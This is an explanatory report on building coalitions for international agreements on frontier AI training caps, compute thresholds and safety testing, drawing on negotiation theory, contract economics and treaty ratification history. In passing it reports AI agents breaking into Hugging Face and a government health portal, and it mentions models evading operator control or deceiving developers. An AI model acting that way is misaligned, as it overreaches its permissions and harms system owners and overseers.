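# Building coalitions for international agreements on frontier AI training and safety testing

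## What would an agreement on frontier AI training and testing cover, and who would have to join?

An international agreement on frontier AI would bind governments, and through them a small number of companies, to common rules on training and testing the most capable general-purpose AI models. By late November 2026, only the beginnings of one existed. In September, the United States and China, where most frontier development takes place, agreed to open a channel for AI incidents and to hold talks that the US government calls the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Researchers have proposed going much further, up to a worldwide ban on training models above a certain size.

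The argument for acting jointly is that a government that restrains only its own developers bears the full burden and may gain little safety. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, note that accidents and misuse cross borders, so national rules may fail to protect even the state that adopts them, while fear of falling behind discourages states from adopting them at all. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, guess that the nearest Chinese company might catch up around six months into an American pause. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that favours a worldwide halt, and somebody who does not share their fears could treat the same estimate as a reason never to pause. People disagree about whether limits on training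 are desirable at all. President Trump told the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in November 2026 that the United States opposes any global regulation that would control or restrain the technology, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Трамп на саміті АТЕС виступив проти глобального регулювання ШІ*. Among researchers, Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, would let frontier training continue under government tests and, eventually, government approval. Scher and colleagues would stop it, though they concede that stopping would forgo useful AI, impose costs on industry and give up the American lead.

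### Training runs, compute and testing

A frontier model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, which determine how it turns an input into an output. In a training run, the developer passes data through the model on thousands of specialised chips and repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve its outputs. A large run lasts months and uses much of a company's computing power. Afterwards the developer usually trains the model further, either on narrower material (fine-tuning) or by rewarding good answers (reinforcement learning). The model's behaviour comes from this training rather than from code written line by line, so the developer cannot tell from the design what the finished model will be able to do.

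Compute is the amount of calculation used to train an AI model. It is measured in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations such as an addition or a multiplication. According to Belfield, OpenAI's GPT-2 took about 2 × 10^21 FLOP and GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 (a 2 followed by 25 zeros), ten thousand times as much. He thought another increase of that size was possible by 2030, in a data centre with tens of millions of chips and the electricity demand of a city of a million people.

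Safety testing is meant to find out what a model can do before it does harm. Testers might check whether it gives real help to someone building a biological weapon, can break into computer systems, or evades its operators' control. In principle, a government would base its rules directly on these abilities, but Belfield explains that people often learn of an ability only after the developer has trained the model, or even released it. Compute is a cruder measure, but it is available earlier. *Recital 112* of the EU AI Act, in Mishcon de Reya's copy, similarly notes that training takes considerable planning and that developers allocate computing resources up front, so they know in advance that a model will be large.

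### Four kinds of obligation

The easiest promise for a party to make is to tell the others when something goes wrong. Washington and Beijing accepted this in principle in September 2026 but left the details open. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes an investor, Stephen Wu, who asked whether the text defines an "incident" and who the contacts are on each side. Specialists differ on what would count as an incident. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo suggests that a likely trigger would be an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks on its own) breaking into websites in the other country. Such break-ins have already happened. Nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise, and Australia later reported that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health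 data portal. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the threshold to be higher, requiring serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

Triolo adds that neither government can pass on what its companies do not report, so each needs a domestic reporting rule first. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, is one such rule. It gives developers of frontier models 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to a state office, and 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But its definition of an incident mostly covers deaths, injuries and very large losses. An agent that broke into a foreign website and hurt nobody would generally fall outside it, unless the agent had also deceived its own developer in a way that pointed to greater catastrophic risk.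 A channel with Triolo's trigger would therefore need a wider reporting rule than California's.

Sharing tests requires the parties to reveal more, and how much more depends on what they share. Methods are the least sensitive. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November 2026 that he expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for evaluating models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Results are more sensitive, because a rival could learn from them how good a model is at attacking computer networks, for example. SB 53 requires large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments and results when they release a model, but lets them redact trade secrets and anything that bears on national security. Letting outsiders do the testing is the most sensitive. Belfield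 expects that independent evaluators will need structured access to the model and perhaps its weights, and anyone with a copy of the weights and enough chips can run the model.

Declaring a large training run means telling other parties about a model that does not exist yet. The closest legal requirement is *Article 52* of the EU AI Act, in the European Commission's text. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing a compute threshold or learning that it will cross it. In the same notice, the developer may argue that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. If the Commission discovers a model that the developer did not report, it can still add it to the list of models with systemic risk. SB 53 has no such duty; its reports are triggered by release, internal use and incidents. The European notice goes to a regulator, not a competitor. Under an international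 agreement, the information would have to reach other governments in some form, and a rival would learn roughly when to expect the next model and how large it will be.

Caps and pauses are the most demanding commitments. A cap forbids training above a set amount of compute, and a pause forbids it for a period. The draft by Scher and colleagues, for instance, would prohibit runs above 10^24 FLOP and put those above 10^22 under supervision. Either rule takes away what the parties are competing for. Hiding a training run also does more harm to the other governments than hiding an accident, because they may lose their position while they comply, rather than just miss a warning. So a cap requires declarations and a good deal of verification, whether by inspectors, by counting chips or by watching data centres from outside.

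### How the law writes a compute threshold

Declarations and caps both need a compute threshold, and two legislatures have already set one in law. *Article 51* of the EU AI Act, in the European Commission's text of July 2026, presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP in total. The developer must then notify the Commission, assess and reduce the risks, report incidents and secure the model against theft, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. A lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP identifies general-purpose models that can generate language, which are subject to lighter documentation duties. California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10^26 FLOP. Belfield's estimate would put GPT-4's training compute at twice the upper European threshold and one-fifth of the Californian one.

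The wording of a compute threshold matters as much as the number. SB 53 counts the original training run together with any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification, so a developer can't avoid the threshold by training a model to just under it and finishing the model afterwards. The law covers developers that have crossed the threshold and those that have started a run and intend to cross it. Its heavier duties apply only to companies whose revenue, combined with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. The European threshold creates a presumption that a developer can contest, and the Commission can also classify a model below the threshold if it judges the model equally capable.

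Any fixed compute threshold goes out of date. As budgets grow, more models cross it, and as algorithms improve, increasingly capable models stay below it. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. *Recital 111* of the EU Act, in the European Commission's text, describes the threshold as an initial one that should change with technology, and the Act requires the Commission to amend it when necessary, without a new law. But Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, wrote in April that tens of models would soon pass a line drawn for the technology of 2023, and that the Commission had not committed to moving it, although experts and EU governments had urged it to. The consolidated text of July still had 10^25. If a single regulator with clear legal authority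 moves this slowly, rival states that must all consent to each revision will probably move more slowly still, unless they agree beforehand who may change the figure and how.

### Who would have to join

The number of parties an agreement needs depends on what it requires them to do. Two governments can run a warning channel by themselves, but a cap on training needs more parties because developers can move their training to wherever the cap does not apply.

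A substantive agreement needs the states that host the leading developers, above all the United States and China, because only they can use ordinary domestic law to make those companies report, test or stop. There are few such companies, and Belfield thought in 2024 that governance could concentrate on the world's five to ten biggest.

The states that control steps in chipmaking would also have to join. Belfield notes that many of these steps depend on one to three companies worldwide, whereas each of the sensitive goods on the nuclear exporters' control lists has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. Most advanced chips are made in Taiwan, using lithography machines from the Netherlands. The United States, Japan and the Netherlands already restrict sales of chips or chipmaking equipment to China, as Ho and colleagues describe. If the chipmaking states joined, they could put pressure on countries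 outside the agreement by withholding chips, and they could provide a record of where new chips go. Beijing does not recognise Taiwan as a state, so negotiators would have to find an indirect way to include it.

States that host large data centres would have to join, because companies can train their models abroad. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department moved to stop Chinese firms from using advanced American chips in third countries. It now requires licences for shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, with an exemption for companies based in the United States, according to the news aggregator Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. The US government evidently sees foreign data centres as a way around its export controls. Companies could use them equally well to get around a training limit, and a host government that had not signed the agreement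 would have no duty to inspect them.

Developers cannot ratify a treaty, but in practice they are parties to the agreement even where it does not name them. They hold nearly all the relevant facts, such as when a run will start, how much compute it will use and what the tests found. Belfield recalls that until shortly before he wrote, governments learned of new models when a company announced them or chose to give notice. Legislation can compel some disclosure, and SB 53 backs its duties with penalties and protects employees who report dangers to the authorities. But testers still need engineers who will set up the model for them, and negotiators need someone to tell them whether a proposed rule makes technical sense.

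### The legal form

Governments can make the same promise in more or less binding forms. A political declaration records what leaders intend but creates no legal duty, so a government that breaks it damages only its reputation. The understandings between Washington and Beijing so far are political declarations. In November 2024 the two sides agreed in Peru to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons (Los Angeles Times, *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*, 2026). Bessent said that Trump and Xi agreed two years later in Shenzhen that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). For the September 2026 deal, each government issued its own statement. China used the term "AI", while the United States used "SI", for super intelligence,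 and said the leaders had agreed to use that term.

An executive agreement binds the United States under international law, as a ratified treaty does, but the president can conclude it without the two-thirds Senate vote that the US Constitution requires for a treaty. He acts either on his own constitutional authority or under powers that Congress has granted. Ratification is the formal act by which a state accepts a treaty as binding after its domestic approvals, which in China come from the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress. An executive agreement is quicker to conclude, but it can rest on little more than the support of one president, and his successor may not share his views. This has already happened in domestic AI policy. President Biden set a reporting threshold of 10^26 FLOP by executive order in 2023, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

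A warning channel can rest on a political declaration, since both sides know that either can stop using it at any time. A cap on training would require companies to give up investments worth billions of dollars, and a government will usually need domestic legislation to impose one, whatever international agreement it has signed. Chan, the Brookings fellow, told AFP that an arms-control treaty for AI is "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

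## Why does the order in which parties are approached matter?

Negotiators who need support from several governments can rarely get it all at once, so they have to decide whom to approach first. The order matters because governments consider who else has signed. A government that would reject an agreement with only one sponsor may accept it once a rival has signed, or the rival's signature may lead it to refuse.

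James Sebenius, a professor at Harvard Business School, analysed the order in which to approach parties, known as sequencing, in a 1996 essay. *Sequencing Bilateral Negotiations with Externalities* (Münster and Reisinger, 2026) reports that his cases ranged from land purchases to political endorsements, and that in each the leader had to choose between starting with the "harder" or the "easier" players. *How to Avoid Intercultural Barriers*, a short Program on Negotiation guide adapted from Sebenius's work, says that the common rules "allies first" and "settle things internally before talking to outsiders" are both unreliable.

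### Mapping backward from the hardest party

Sebenius and his co-author David Lax recommend a method they call backward mapping, in which the negotiator starts by picturing the agreement she wants. She lists everyone who is or might be involved, what each wants, and what each would do without a deal. For every party, she estimates how difficult it would be to win its consent, what she would have to give up to get it, and how much it would be worth. She also notes who influences whom.

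Then she picks the party that is hardest to persuade and asks which earlier agreements, among which other parties, would make it most likely to accept her terms. She takes the most difficult of those other parties, asks the same question, and continues until she reaches somebody she can approach now. The guide compares this to managing a complex project by planning backward from the endpoint to the present.

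Suppose the hardest party to bring into a training cap is a country that earns a lot from hosting data centres and doesn't want inspectors in them. It might join if the chipmaking states had already agreed to supply only inspected sites. Those states would lose sales, so they might agree only if the governments whose companies buy most of their chips supported the plan. The negotiator would then start with those governments, go next to the chipmaking states, and approach the host country last.

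The map of parties depends heavily on which ones tend to defer to which others, and who owes whom a favour. If three governments usually wait for a fourth before they take a position, persuading the fourth first can help win the other three. Hostility also matters, because some governments refuse to negotiate alongside certain others, and an early signature can then lose the negotiator several later ones.

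Timing also matters, because a party that would refuse today might accept in a year. MIT OpenCourseWare's teaching slides *Negotiation and Coalition Building* (2009) suggest four questions to ask before each approach. How likely is this party to agree now? How much would its consent help win over the others? What would have to be given up to get that consent, including the support of any parties it drives away? How much damage would a refusal do? People easily forget the last question. When a prominent government refuses publicly, it gives every hesitant government a reason to refuse too.

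### The 1990 coalition against Iraq

After Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, the United States set out to build a worldwide coalition against Iraq. Israel appeared to be America's strongest ally in the region, so the rule of "allies first" would have put it at or near the top of the list. But Israel's formal membership might have kept many Arab states out. According to a guide from the Program on Negotiation, the US government therefore excluded Israel and started its negotiations elsewhere. The guide describes Israel's membership as "tacit", meaning that Israel was on the coalition's side without formally belonging to it.

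Washington badly wanted Arab governments to join, because a coalition of only Western countries would have made the war look like a Western attack on an Arab state. The Arab governments were also the ones it could most easily lose, and Israel joining was one of the surest ways to lose them.

MIT OpenCourseWare gives the early recruitment of Britain and Saudi Arabia as its example of good timing. The two probably served different purposes. Britain was a close ally and likely to accept, so Washington risked little by asking. Saudi Arabia borders both Iraq and Kuwait, and its consent would have made it easier for other Arab governments to join. Recruiting Israel first would presumably have made the Saudi decision much harder.

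The coalition could leave Israel out only because it did not need Israel's signature. Israel had its own reasons to want Iraq contained and would benefit from the coalition's success whether or not it was a member. An ally that had to take on obligations, or that cared more about recognition than about the outcome, would have been harder to leave out.

This is a single case, and people who teach sequencing chose it because it illustrates their point. Nobody can know how many Arab governments would have stayed out of a coalition that included Israel. The United States could also offer potential members a lot, including military protection and money, so the order in which it approached them doesn't fully explain why they joined.

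Taiwan poses a similar problem for an agreement on frontier AI, since China might refuse to sign if Taiwan did. But an agreement that relies on controlling chips needs Taiwan's active cooperation, whereas the 1990 coalition mainly needed Israel to stay out of the conflict. Negotiators might have to work through Taiwanese companies, or through a separate arrangement between Taiwan and a member government.

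### Working out the odds

In an invented example, a negotiator needs two governments to agree. Approached on its own, the easy one would accept with a probability of 0.8 and the hard one with a probability of 0.3. If neither government's decision affected the other's, the chance of getting both would be 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 in either order. The order can matter when the first government's consent changes the second's chance of accepting.

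| Who comes first | Effect of the first party's consent | Chance that both accept |
|---|---|---|
| Hard party | Raises the easy party's chance from 0.8 to 0.9 | 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27 |
| Easy party | Raises the hard party's chance from 0.3 to 0.6 | 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 |
| Easy party | Lowers the hard party's chance from 0.3 to 0.1 | 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 |

The negotiator should start with the easy party if its consent would reassure the hard one, and with the hard party if the easy party's consent would put it off, as Israel's would have in 1990. The break-even point is about 0.34, since 0.8 × 0.34 is roughly 0.27. So with these numbers, starting with the easy party is worthwhile only if its consent helps at least a little to persuade the hard party. If its consent makes no difference, starting with the hard party is slightly better.

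This argument assumes that one government's consent changes the other's decision. Suppose instead that a recent accident had frightened both governments, and each had privately made up its mind. One government's consent would then be good evidence that the other would agree, but the order of approach wouldn't affect the chance of getting both to agree. So the fact that two countries usually vote together doesn't show that persuading one will persuade the other.

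The table also shows only the probability of complete success. If the negotiator starts with the hard party, it will refuse 70% of the time, and the easy party may hear about it. Suppose that a refusal cuts the easy party's chance of accepting from 0.8 to 0.5. The probability that the easy party joins, with or without the hard one, is then 0.27 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.62, compared with 0.8 if the negotiator approaches it first. A training cap that only one party accepts may be worth very little, because developers could move to the other country. An exchange of testing methods would still be useful with one party, so starting with the easy party looks better in that case.

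### When parties gain or lose from each other's deals

Economists study a closely related problem called contracting with externalities. An externality is an effect that one party's deal has on somebody else. In the usual model, one party (the principal) makes separate deals with several others (the agents), and each agent cares what the others agree to. The European Commission was the principal in 2020, when it bought Covid-19 vaccines from one manufacturer after another and announced the number of doses after each deal.

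Münster and Reisinger ask which of two agents the principal should deal with first when the agents differ in bargaining power, which they model as the chance of getting to make a take-it-or-leave-it offer. Bargaining power is different from reluctance. The Netherlands might be willing to join an agreement on frontier AI and still drive a hard bargain, because chipmakers depend on its lithography machines.

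They find that the total gain is largest when the principal deals with the stronger agent first, whether the externalities are positive or negative. The principal keeps only part of the gain from her second deal, so when she bargains over the first, she gives too little weight to its effect on the second. This distorts the first deal. The distortion is smaller when the weaker agent comes last, because she then expects to keep a larger share of the second gain.

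The principal may prefer the opposite order. If each agent benefits when the other signs (a positive externality), the first agent expects to benefit from the second deal. When the principal makes the offer, she can charge him for that expected benefit, and she makes the offer more often when he is weak. She therefore often prefers to start with the weaker agent, even though the total gain is smaller, sometimes close to zero. With negative externalities, she would have to compensate the first agent for the harm he expects, so she prefers to start with the stronger one.

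Münster and Reisinger note that Sebenius and Lax also advise starting with the easy parties when players benefit from each other's agreements. If "easy" means "weak", this matches their own result about what is best for the principal. In their model, however, this order can be bad for the parties as a whole, and when the benefits are very large, the principal may do better to start with the stronger agent. If the externalities are positive, she may also prefer to negotiate with both agents at the same time.

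### One offer at a time

Influence between parties can also be used against them. Segal (1999) observes in *Contracting with Externalities* that a principal who makes public offers must give each agent at least what he could expect if he refused. She therefore earns more when refusing is less attractive, and she will shape her deals with the other agents to make it so.

One of Segal's examples is a monopolist whose contracts forbid customers to buy from a rival. The rival needs enough customers who haven't signed to make entering the market worthwhile. Each customer who signs makes the rival less likely to enter, which harms the other customers.

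In a hypothetical example, three customers would each save 10 if the rival entered. The monopolist earns 8 from each of them, 24 in total, as long as the rival stays out. The rival will enter if at least two customers are free, so the monopolist has to sign up two. If both demanded the 10 they would give up, the monopolist would pay 20 and keep 4.

The monopolist can do far better by approaching the customers one at a time. The first customer realises that refusing will not bring the rival in, because the monopolist could still afford to pay the other two 10 each, so he signs for almost nothing. The second customer also signs, because if he refused, the monopolist would pay the third 10 to protect 16 of its profits. Once two customers have signed, the rival stays out and the third customer's refusal is worthless. The three customers together lose 30, and the monopolist keeps 24.

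In Segal's model, the principal makes all her offers simultaneously. Genicot and Ray (2003), in *Contracts and Externalities*, let the principal choose how to approach the agents over time, and assume that an agent does better outside a contract when more of the others are still free. The principal first makes good offers to several agents at once, which reduces the number who are still free. She then approaches the rest one by one and offers them terms close to the worst that any agent could expect on his own. Chen (2019) finds a similar pattern in a model of vote buying, where a leader pays members up front for their support. She pays the early ones in full because she can't do without them, and the later ones next to nothing.

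The customers could defend themselves by acting together. If any two of the three could bind themselves to refuse, the rival would enter and all three would save 10. But an informal understanding may not hold, since the monopolist can try to buy off one of them. Genicot and Ray find that agents can sometimes hold the principal off for a while if she can return to the same agent repeatedly. The more patient the agents are, the longer they can delay. They still give in eventually, and they always end up worse off than if they had all stayed free. To resist for good, they would need a commitment that no agent can leave unilaterally.

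The principal can use linked commitments too. Segal shows that if the principal can make each deal depend on how the other agents respond, her best plan produces the largest total gain and threatens anyone who refuses with the harshest available punishment. A treaty's minimum participation clause, which binds nobody until enough states have joined, is a milder version of this. The principal's plan works because every agent knows that his answer affects the outcome. Segal finds that in a large group with small, random failures to respond, individual answers stop mattering and the inefficiency returns. This problem should be less serious for an agreement on frontier AI, which has few indispensable members, than for, say, a company with thousands of shareholders.

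How eager governments are to join depends on how the agreement affects those outside it. A training cap that prevents a catastrophe also protects non-members, so each government is tempted to let others accept the cap. Segal's model predicts that too little gets agreed in such cases. If members also shared chips and withheld them from everyone else, staying outside would become more harmful as membership grew, and governments would have reason to join quickly. The model then predicts that too much gets agreed, because governments sign partly to escape a harm that the agreement itself creates.

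### States can change their minds

These models assume that parties stay bound by what they sign. Münster and Reisinger rule out renegotiation because time pressure or legal costs often prevent it in practice. That assumption is reasonable for firms, whose contracts courts can enforce. But a sovereign state can withdraw from an agreement or ask to reopen it, and usually no court can force it to comply.

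If the two customers who signed could cancel as soon as the rival appeared, their signatures would no longer give the monopolist a cheap way to keep the rival out. A sponsor who signs up governments by making them afraid of being left out has the same problem, because they have little reason to stay once that fear passes. Early consent is also less persuasive when parties can leave. A hard party that joined because an easy party did will want to know whether the easy party will still be there after its next election.

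*Multilateral Contracting with Externalities* (Gomes, 2005) models a more flexible arrangement, in which parties write contracts and renegotiate them over time. *Contracting with externalities and outside options* (2006) finds that if what a party gets by walking away doesn't depend on what the others do, bargaining is efficient unless the parties fail to coordinate. If it does depend on what the others do, every equilibrium may be inefficient. The second case applies to an agreement on frontier AI, because the models that members build or refrain from building would affect countries outside it.

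Economists have applied this kind of model to states. In *Negotiating Free Trade*, a lead country either makes one offer to two others or approaches them in turn, and they can only accept or reject what it offers. Real governments can also make a counterproposal, or approach the next country on the list before the lead country does. They may not know the order, since a negotiator can sometimes gain by hiding it.

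Another difficulty is that the models let the principal compensate an agent with money, while a government that gives up frontier training would probably want security guarantees, chips or access to other countries' models. Much of that would arrive years later, if at all. Chen finds that up-front payments let a leader pass policies that she could not pass with promises alone, because the payments commit her. A sponsor might therefore do better to deliver some chips when the agreement is signed than to promise a larger supply that its successor would have to deliver.

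The models also treat each party as a single decision-maker. But a president can accept an agreement and then fail to get it through the legislature, and a president's acceptance without legislative approval gives the next government much less reason to join.

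## How do negotiators get a mandate at home?

A mandate is domestic authority to negotiate, sign or ratify an agreement. A president may have authority to negotiate but lack the votes to ratify, and foreign governments usually want to know whether the votes are there before they concede anything.

### The two-level game

The political scientist Robert Putnam (1988) described diplomacy as a game that leaders play on two boards at once. On one board, a leader bargains with foreign governments, and on the other, with the people at home whose consent she needs, such as legislators, ministries, industries and unions. A move that makes sense on one board can do serious harm on the other. Robert Strauss, the American trade representative during the Tokyo Round of the 1970s, recalled that he spent as much time negotiating with American industry, labour and Congress as with foreign governments.

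Putnam divides the process into two stages. Negotiators first reach a tentative agreement. Each side's constituents then accept or reject it as it stands, because any amendment would reopen the talks. His definition of ratification includes any domestic decision the agreement needs to take effect, even if nobody votes. Ratification fails, for example, if unions refuse to cooperate with an austerity programme that their government has promised the International Monetary Fund. Similarly, AI developers could defeat an agreement on safety testing by refusing to set up their models for the testers.

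A negotiator's win-set is all the deals her domestic ratifiers would accept. Suppose two states are negotiating how strictly to limit training, on a scale from 0 (no limit) to 100 (a complete halt). State A wants a lax agreement, and its ratifiers would accept anything from 0 to 40. State B wants a strict one, and its ratifiers would accept anything from 30 to 80. Any deal between 30 and 40 would pass in both countries, and if the negotiators split the difference, they would settle on 35.

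Suppose A's legislature becomes more hostile and its upper limit falls to 32. Only deals between 30 and 32 remain, and splitting the difference gives 31. A's negotiator has less room to bargain but gets a better deal. If the limit falls to 25, however, the win-sets no longer overlap and there is no deal.

A small win-set also makes a signature less reliable. Putnam distinguishes a government that breaks its word because it benefits from cheating (voluntary defection) from one that cannot get its promise approved at home (involuntary defection). For example, American negotiators agreed to abolish a customs rule known as the American Selling Price, but Congress refused. Verification doesn't help much with involuntary defection, since the legislature's vote is already public.

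The size of a win-set depends above all on what the ratifiers expect to happen without an agreement. They compare the deal with that outcome rather than with the deal they wanted, so they will accept more when the alternative looks worse. Negotiators can also win support with side payments, which are benefits unrelated to the main deal. Putnam points out that these work best when they go to people who might change their votes. A concession worth billions to a country may not help ratification if it benefits only those who already supported the agreement.

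Divided opinion can make a deal easier. In an example adapted from Putnam, 45% of legislators would accept only an agreement on safety testing, 45% would accept only a training cap, and 10% would accept either. Each agreement would win a 55% majority, so the negotiator could agree to whichever one the other side preferred. If 90% would accept only testing, she could not offer a cap. With a two-thirds rule, however, the divided legislature would reject both.

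### Does weak support at home strengthen a negotiator?

The economist Thomas Schelling argued in 1960 that a negotiator can gain power from being visibly unable to concede. American officials have often used this argument. During the Panama Canal talks in the 1970s, the secretary of state repeatedly warned the Panamanians that at least 67 senators would have to approve the treaty. State A benefits in the same way when its limit falls from 40 to 32.

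But B has to believe that the limit is 32. Suppose B knows only that it is either 32 or 40, and A's negotiator says 32 in both cases. B's minimum is 30, so accepting 32 gives B a certain gain of 2. If B insists on 40, it gains 10 when the claim is false and nothing when it is true. B should therefore accept 32 only if it thinks the claim is more than 80% likely to be true. If it thinks the odds are even, it will insist on 40, and half the time the talks will fail.

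Tarar (2001), in *International Bargaining with Two-Sided Domestic Constraints*, studied a model in which both negotiators have to satisfy somebody at home. If one is tightly constrained and the other is not, the tightly constrained one gets a better deal than if neither were constrained, as Schelling would predict. But when the two sides are unsure of each other's constraints, there is one equilibrium in which they delay so long that both end up worse off than if neither had been constrained.

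Elections can also discourage leaders from making a deal. *In the Shadow of Elections* (2023) presents a model in which a hawk's reputation for toughness gives her an advantage in bargaining. If voters choose candidates based on what they expect them to do next, that advantage can lead her to reject a deal that would help both countries. A leader who has built her career on being tough with China might likewise gain more from leaving a dispute open than from settling it.

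Humphreys finds that negotiators benefit from division at home on the questions where they disagree with each other, and from unity at home on the questions where they agree. If American and Chinese negotiators both want a warning channel, for example, a quarrel in Congress over whether to have one helps neither side.

Weak support at home helps a negotiator only when everyone can see that her legislature will pass the deal on the table but nothing more generous. In 1978, before a summit in Bonn, President Carter sent Senator Robert Byrd to Germany and then explained his political problems to Chancellor Schmidt in person. He wanted Schmidt to understand that Congress would not let him lift price controls on American oil immediately, but that he could do it by 1981. A leader who is merely unpopular cannot assure her partners that she will deliver, so they will discount whatever she promises.

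### Who has to ratify

In the United States, a treaty needs the votes of two-thirds of the senators present, so 34 of the 100 can block one. Putnam thinks this rule strengthens American negotiators but makes other governments warier of dealing with them. An executive agreement doesn't need a two-thirds vote, though a president may still ask both houses of Congress to approve it. In 1972, Congress approved the SALT I interim agreement, which limited American and Soviet missile launchers, by 88 to 2 in the Senate and 329 to 7 in the House. For trade, Congress agreed in 1974 to vote on finished agreements without amending them, which reassured partners who remembered the American Selling Price.

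The European Union settles the negotiator's mandate before talks begin. Under Article 218 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, the Commission normally recommends opening negotiations, and the Council, which represents the member governments, authorises them. The Council can give the negotiator written directives and appoint a committee that the negotiator must consult. It later decides whether to sign and conclude the agreement, usually by a qualified majority (55% of the member states, with 65% of the population). The European Parliament must also consent if the agreement covers a field in which it normally legislates together with the Council, as it did for the AI Act. If the agreement also covers powers that the member states have kept for themselves, each state normally has to ratify it too. National security is one of those powers, so an agreement on testing models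 for military abilities could need ratification by all 27 member states.

In China, the State Council negotiates agreements and the Standing Committee then votes on ratification. The vote is seldom in doubt, because the Communist Party's leadership settles the question beforehand. Putnam notes that diplomats from an entrenched dictatorship find it harder to plead domestic pressure, because few people believe them. They may still face such pressure, and he gives the example of Japan in 1930, where the armed forces had a special role in ratifying a naval treaty. Chinese ministries, the military and the large AI companies could limit what Beijing can accept, and foreign negotiators might not know where the limit lies.

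The UN General Assembly can give a different kind of mandate by calling a conference to negotiate a treaty. In December 2016 it voted 113 to 35, with 13 abstentions, to open talks on banning nuclear weapons, and the conference adopted a treaty the following July. No state with nuclear weapons took part. A General Assembly mandate sets the place, timetable and subject of the talks, but negotiators still need consent at home. A majority could also open talks on a cap on AI training without the countries that do most of the training.

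### Asking before signature and after it

In July 1997, months before governments concluded the Kyoto climate agreement, the US Senate passed the Byrd-Hagel resolution by 95 to 0. It said that the United States should not sign an agreement that would seriously harm the American economy, or one that limited developed countries' emissions unless developing countries took on commitments in the same period. The resolution had no legal force, but the Senate must approve treaties by a two-thirds majority, so such a treaty would fail if even 34 of those 95 senators voted against it.

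The American negotiators in the UN climate talks had two contradictory mandates. Governments had agreed in Berlin in 1995 that the new round would add no commitments for developing countries, but the US Senate opposed a treaty that bound only developed countries. The negotiators still accepted the Kyoto Protocol in December 1997, which set targets for developed countries only. President Clinton's administration signed it in 1998 but never sent it to the Senate, and President Bush abandoned it in 2001.

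By Schelling's argument, the Senate's unanimous resolution should have greatly strengthened the American negotiators' position. It failed to do so because its demands fell outside the developing countries' win-set, the range of agreements they could get approved at home. Everyone could see from the resolution, months in advance, that an American signature would count for little, but the Berlin decision had fixed the terms two years earlier. A sponsor of a frontier AI agreement would want to know the Senate's conditions before agreeing with other governments on what the talks will cover.

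President Kennedy obtained the Senate's consent to the 1963 nuclear test ban treaty about seven weeks after it was signed. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the treaty, which banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, on 5 August. Kennedy submitted it to the Senate three days later with his *Special Message to the Senate on the Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (1963). The Senate held nearly three weeks of hearings and eleven days of formal debate, according to Time's *Foreign Relations*, and approved the treaty by 80 to 19 on 24 September.

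Kennedy needed Republican votes to ratify the test ban treaty, because about one Democrat in six voted no. Fascinating Politics' *The Ratification of the Partial Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2025), a history blog's account, stresses the role of Everett Dirksen, the Republican leader, who could sway conservative Democrats as well as his own party. Dirksen was sceptical at first. The Joint Chiefs of Staff supported the treaty on condition that the government kept up a vigorous programme of underground tests and stayed ready to resume the kinds of test the treaty banned. Their support let senators vote yes without looking careless about defence.

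The Senate's next big vote on a test ban ended in rejection. Clinton signed the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, which forbids all nuclear explosions, in September 1996 and submitted it to the Senate a year later. Arms Control Association's *Senate Rejects Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty; Clinton Vows to Continue Moratorium* describes how Jesse Helms, the Republican chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, refused to consider it until the Senate had dealt with two other agreements, one of them the Kyoto Protocol. In 1999 the Democrats threatened to hold up Senate business unless they got a debate. The Republican leader, Trent Lott, then surprised them by offering an early vote after 18 hours of debate, which they accepted.

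By the time the treaty's supporters realised how few votes they had, they could not call off the vote. Sixty-two senators said they would prefer to postpone it, but changing the timetable required the consent of all 100, and a few conservatives wanted the treaty defeated. On 13 October it lost by 48 to 51, 19 votes short of the two-thirds it needed. Byrd, the senator whom Carter had sent to Bonn, voted "present".

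Lott offered the vote because he already believed he could win it, so the treaty's defeat can't simply be blamed on the rushed debate. In 1999 there were also substantive reasons to oppose the ban that had not existed in 1963. Clinton's treaty would have permanently banned the underground testing that Kennedy's had allowed, and critics doubted that the United States could detect small Russian tests or keep its own weapons reliable without testing them. The public mood was different too. Arms Control Association's *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50* notes that the 1963 negotiations followed the Cuban missile crisis and continuing protests against the hazards of atmospheric tests. The three-year wait after signature probably made things worse for Clinton, since it gave opponents time to organise and left one committee chairman in control of the treaty's progress.

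### Hawks, doves and the price of consent

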